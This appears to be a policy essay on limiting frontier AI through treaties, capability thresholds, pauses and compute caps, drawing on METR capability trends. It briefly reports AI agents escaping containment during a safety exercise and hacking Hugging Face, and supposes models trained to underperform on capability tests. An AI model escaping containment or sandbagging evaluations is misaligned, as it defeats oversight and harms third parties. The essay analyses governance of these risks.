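Waiting can do harm too, and the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose a two-year wait would reveal whether some new ability is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 10 percent. Acting now does less expected harm only if acting too late would do more than nine times as much harm as two years of needless limits. If the chance is 1 percent, the ratio has to be more than 99. People who fear human extinction think the ratio is far higher than 99. People who expect AI to produce new medicines soon may think two years of needless limits would lead to thousands of deaths.

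The calculation also depends on governments acting on what they learn. Agreeing on a definition in Geneva did not make Russia or the United States more willing to accept binding rules.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. He favoured arrangements that people could adjust as evidence came in, and several proposals for frontier AI try to create such arrangements.

### Fewer makers and far more users

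Training a leading AI model requires a huge data centre full of specialised chips, whereas drones can run on cheap hobbyist computers. Chesterman writes that a small number of companies in a few countries control the chips, cloud services and model development.

Inspectors can look for the construction of new data centres. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned gigawatt-sized one will take twelve. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, so such a site would be hard to hide. A government that secretly wanted to double its computing capacity would need months of building work, whereas an army can reload forbidden drone software the day after an inspection.

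But counting chips does not show what they are computing, so inspectors would also need access to records or some way to monitor the chips themselves. The advantage also applies mainly to training. Once a model has been trained, a company can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and run it on far fewer chips than training required. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can take them back.

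Frontier AI has few developers, which also makes it harder to limit when a government refuses to take part. A treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve something without Russia, but a hundred states could not limit frontier AI without the United States and China, because those states would control few of the leading developers.

Those two governments do have power over the companies. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, which shows that a single state can limit access to the hardware. But its policy has been unstable. Chesterman recounts that the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and that the Trump administration declined to enforce the rule that contained them. By mid-2026, the Trump administration, worried about cybersecurity, was offering to review frontier models before release, though companies could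 decline and the tests were secret.

People who use a technology gain an interest in keeping it, and this makes frontier AI much harder to limit than autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would mostly affect armies and their suppliers, while broad limits on AI would affect office workers, students, hospitals and investors. Chesterman notes that large parts of the economy now depend on the AI companies' success. The same general-purpose model can also help with both homework and military planning, so a government cannot ban the military version without affecting the civilian one.

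It is therefore too late to limit frontier AI before anyone uses it. Governments can still set limits before AI gains a particular ability, such as copying itself to other computers and running there without permission. This aim is narrower, but it would face less opposition because nobody yet earns a living from that ability. Companies that expect to profit from it would still object.

### How far AI could advance in two years

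The expert group on autonomous weapons has a new two-year mandate. Figures from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, suggest how much frontier AI could change in two years.

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its researchers define task length as their estimate of how long skilled people need for the task, and most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026.

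At one doubling every 3.6 months, two years contain about 6.7 doublings, which is roughly a hundredfold increase (2^6.7). The table compares this with two slower rates that METR (2026) had estimated in January, one for the period since 2023 and one for its full record.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Increase | What a 27-hour horizon would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 6.7 | About 100 times | About 2,700 hours |
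| 131 days (since 2023) | 5.6 | About 48 times | About 1,300 hours |
| 197 days (full record) | 3.7 | About 13 times | About 350 hours |

The last column ranges from about two months to about sixteen months of a skilled person's work, at 167 working hours a month. The expert group will meet for ten days a year. If a similar group regulated frontier AI, the time horizon would double about once for every three days it met, at the fastest rate in the table.

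These numbers can make AI seem more capable than it is. A note by one of the measure's main developers, published by METR (2026), explains that a model with a four-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person four hours. The model usually finishes them much faster, so it does not necessarily work alone for four hours. A 50% failure rate is far too high for many jobs. The note adds that doubling the time horizon does not double the share of work AI can take over, and that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

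The extrapolation is even less reliable. Before the November update, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction. According to the January note, speculation about horizons of months or years is "fraught", partly because people do most projects of that length together and METR's tasks were for one worker.

The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving on work that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

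The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on this measure are far too high. He compares them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These gaps are a little over five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the forecast level in real work about a year and a half late. That would give diplomats some extra time but not decades. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, and if that continues, the delay will lengthen.

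The pace could also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises another METR study, which found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to AI research probably explains most of the acceleration.

Every rate in the table implies that delegates who began by studying one generation of models would end up writing rules for a very different one. The figures don't measure danger, however, because a model with a time horizon of a day could help someone attack a power grid while one with a horizon of a year could be harmless.

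### Limits tied to capabilities

Governments could agree now on a rule that takes effect only when a model reaches a certain level of ability. They would have to describe what they want to prevent, but not predict when a model will reach that level. Matthijs Maas, whose book Chesterman reviews, prefers this approach to banning techniques, since most techniques also have harmless uses.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the most prominent proposal of this kind. More than 300 well-known people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They want governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with strong enforcement. The organisers give examples of possible prohibitions without endorsing any in particular, such as bans on AI that helps people develop weapons of mass destruction, or that copies or significantly improves itself without human authorisation.

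Another possible red line is the use of weapons that kill people without "meaningful human control". People dispute what that phrase means, and putting it on a list of red lines will not make it clearer. Limits on frontier AI could stall over definitions too.

The deadline has almost passed without such an agreement. The organisers' plan was more modest than their demand. By the end of 2026, they hoped for either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing governments launching them. Either would have started talks without settling the rules.

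A more technical objection is that, as Finke points out, nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate evasion. A company could keep its model officially below the limit by training it to do badly on the test. OpenAI has an internal policy of halting development of models with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards, but a company can rewrite its own policy. A treaty would need independent testers with access to the models.

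The threshold also has to leave room for delay. If governments needed a year to enforce the rule after a model triggered it, and time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, new models could have horizons ten times as long by the time enforcement began. Setting the threshold far below the dangerous level would solve this but restrict many harmless models, which people who favour waiting want to avoid.

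### Pauses

A pause gives governments time to write rules while the technology stands still. In 2023, more than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders asked AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, but the companies did not. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has since said he would back a pause if other companies and countries also paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said he favours trying to slow down on a similar condition.

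In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had set up rules and a review process (Sanders Senate office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements with other countries against superintelligence.

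The bill is partly a reaction to past harm. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), its sponsors referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This fits Chesterman's view that crises lead to rules, though the bill has not become law.

Its definition of superintelligence is very broad, including any system that matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would make today's AI illegal. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, but a regulator could hardly test for that directly.

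The length of the pause depends more on politics than on safety. Congress could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to fund the agency, or a hurried agency could end it before anyone understood the risks. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, so the United States could also lose its lead if it alone paused for longer than that. Supporters can reply that a lead is worth little if the winner cannot control what it builds, but that argument supports a joint pause, which a US law cannot impose on China.

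### Agreements among a few capable states

Countries frustrated with the Convention have negotiated elsewhere before. Uppsala University (2026) describes how a group of states began the Oslo Process on cluster munitions in 2007. They committed to a shared goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, and agreed on a treaty in 2008.

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need to include the states that can build the models, not just those willing to join. Finke imagines a treaty between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and offers draft text for major governments. According to the paper, older treaties show that such mechanisms are feasible but do not guarantee success with AI.

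A small group can negotiate faster than 128 parties that each have a veto. The United States and China have also reached one agreement on AI, a 2024 statement by their leaders that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. However, neither country was known to be planning to let AI control those decisions, so both gave up little by agreeing. A cap on training would require both to give up something they want.

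A cap on computing power would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities, but it would not stop progress. Finke notes that companies would keep improving their data and methods. If, for example, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, after two years developers could do as much under the cap as they once could with eight times the computing power. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap. In Finke's scenario, they also cannot shut down one another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation.

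### Review and expiry

Agreements can include a date for reconsidering them, which makes an early mistake easier to correct. Finke examined major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none included conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with countries that wanted to leave before then.

Finke recommends that the treaty initially last five years. A new organisation would use that time to work out the conditions for safely exceeding the cap, including protection against AI that escapes human control and against catastrophic misuse. If the parties could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because a state outside the treaty might catch up by building a data centre in about that time.

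Finke acknowledges that a fixed end date has drawbacks. Developers can prepare to expand the day after the limits expire, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. Exit clauses also carry a risk. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty with Russia that limited missile defences.

The rule for what happens when the parties disagree may matter even more. Under Finke's plan, a state that wants the limits gone can reject every proposed condition and every extension until the five years run out. If the limits stayed in force until everyone agreed to relax them, a single state could keep them forever, and governments might refuse to join. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the signatories could decide. That would remove the single state's veto, but negotiators would first have to agree on who belonged to the subset.
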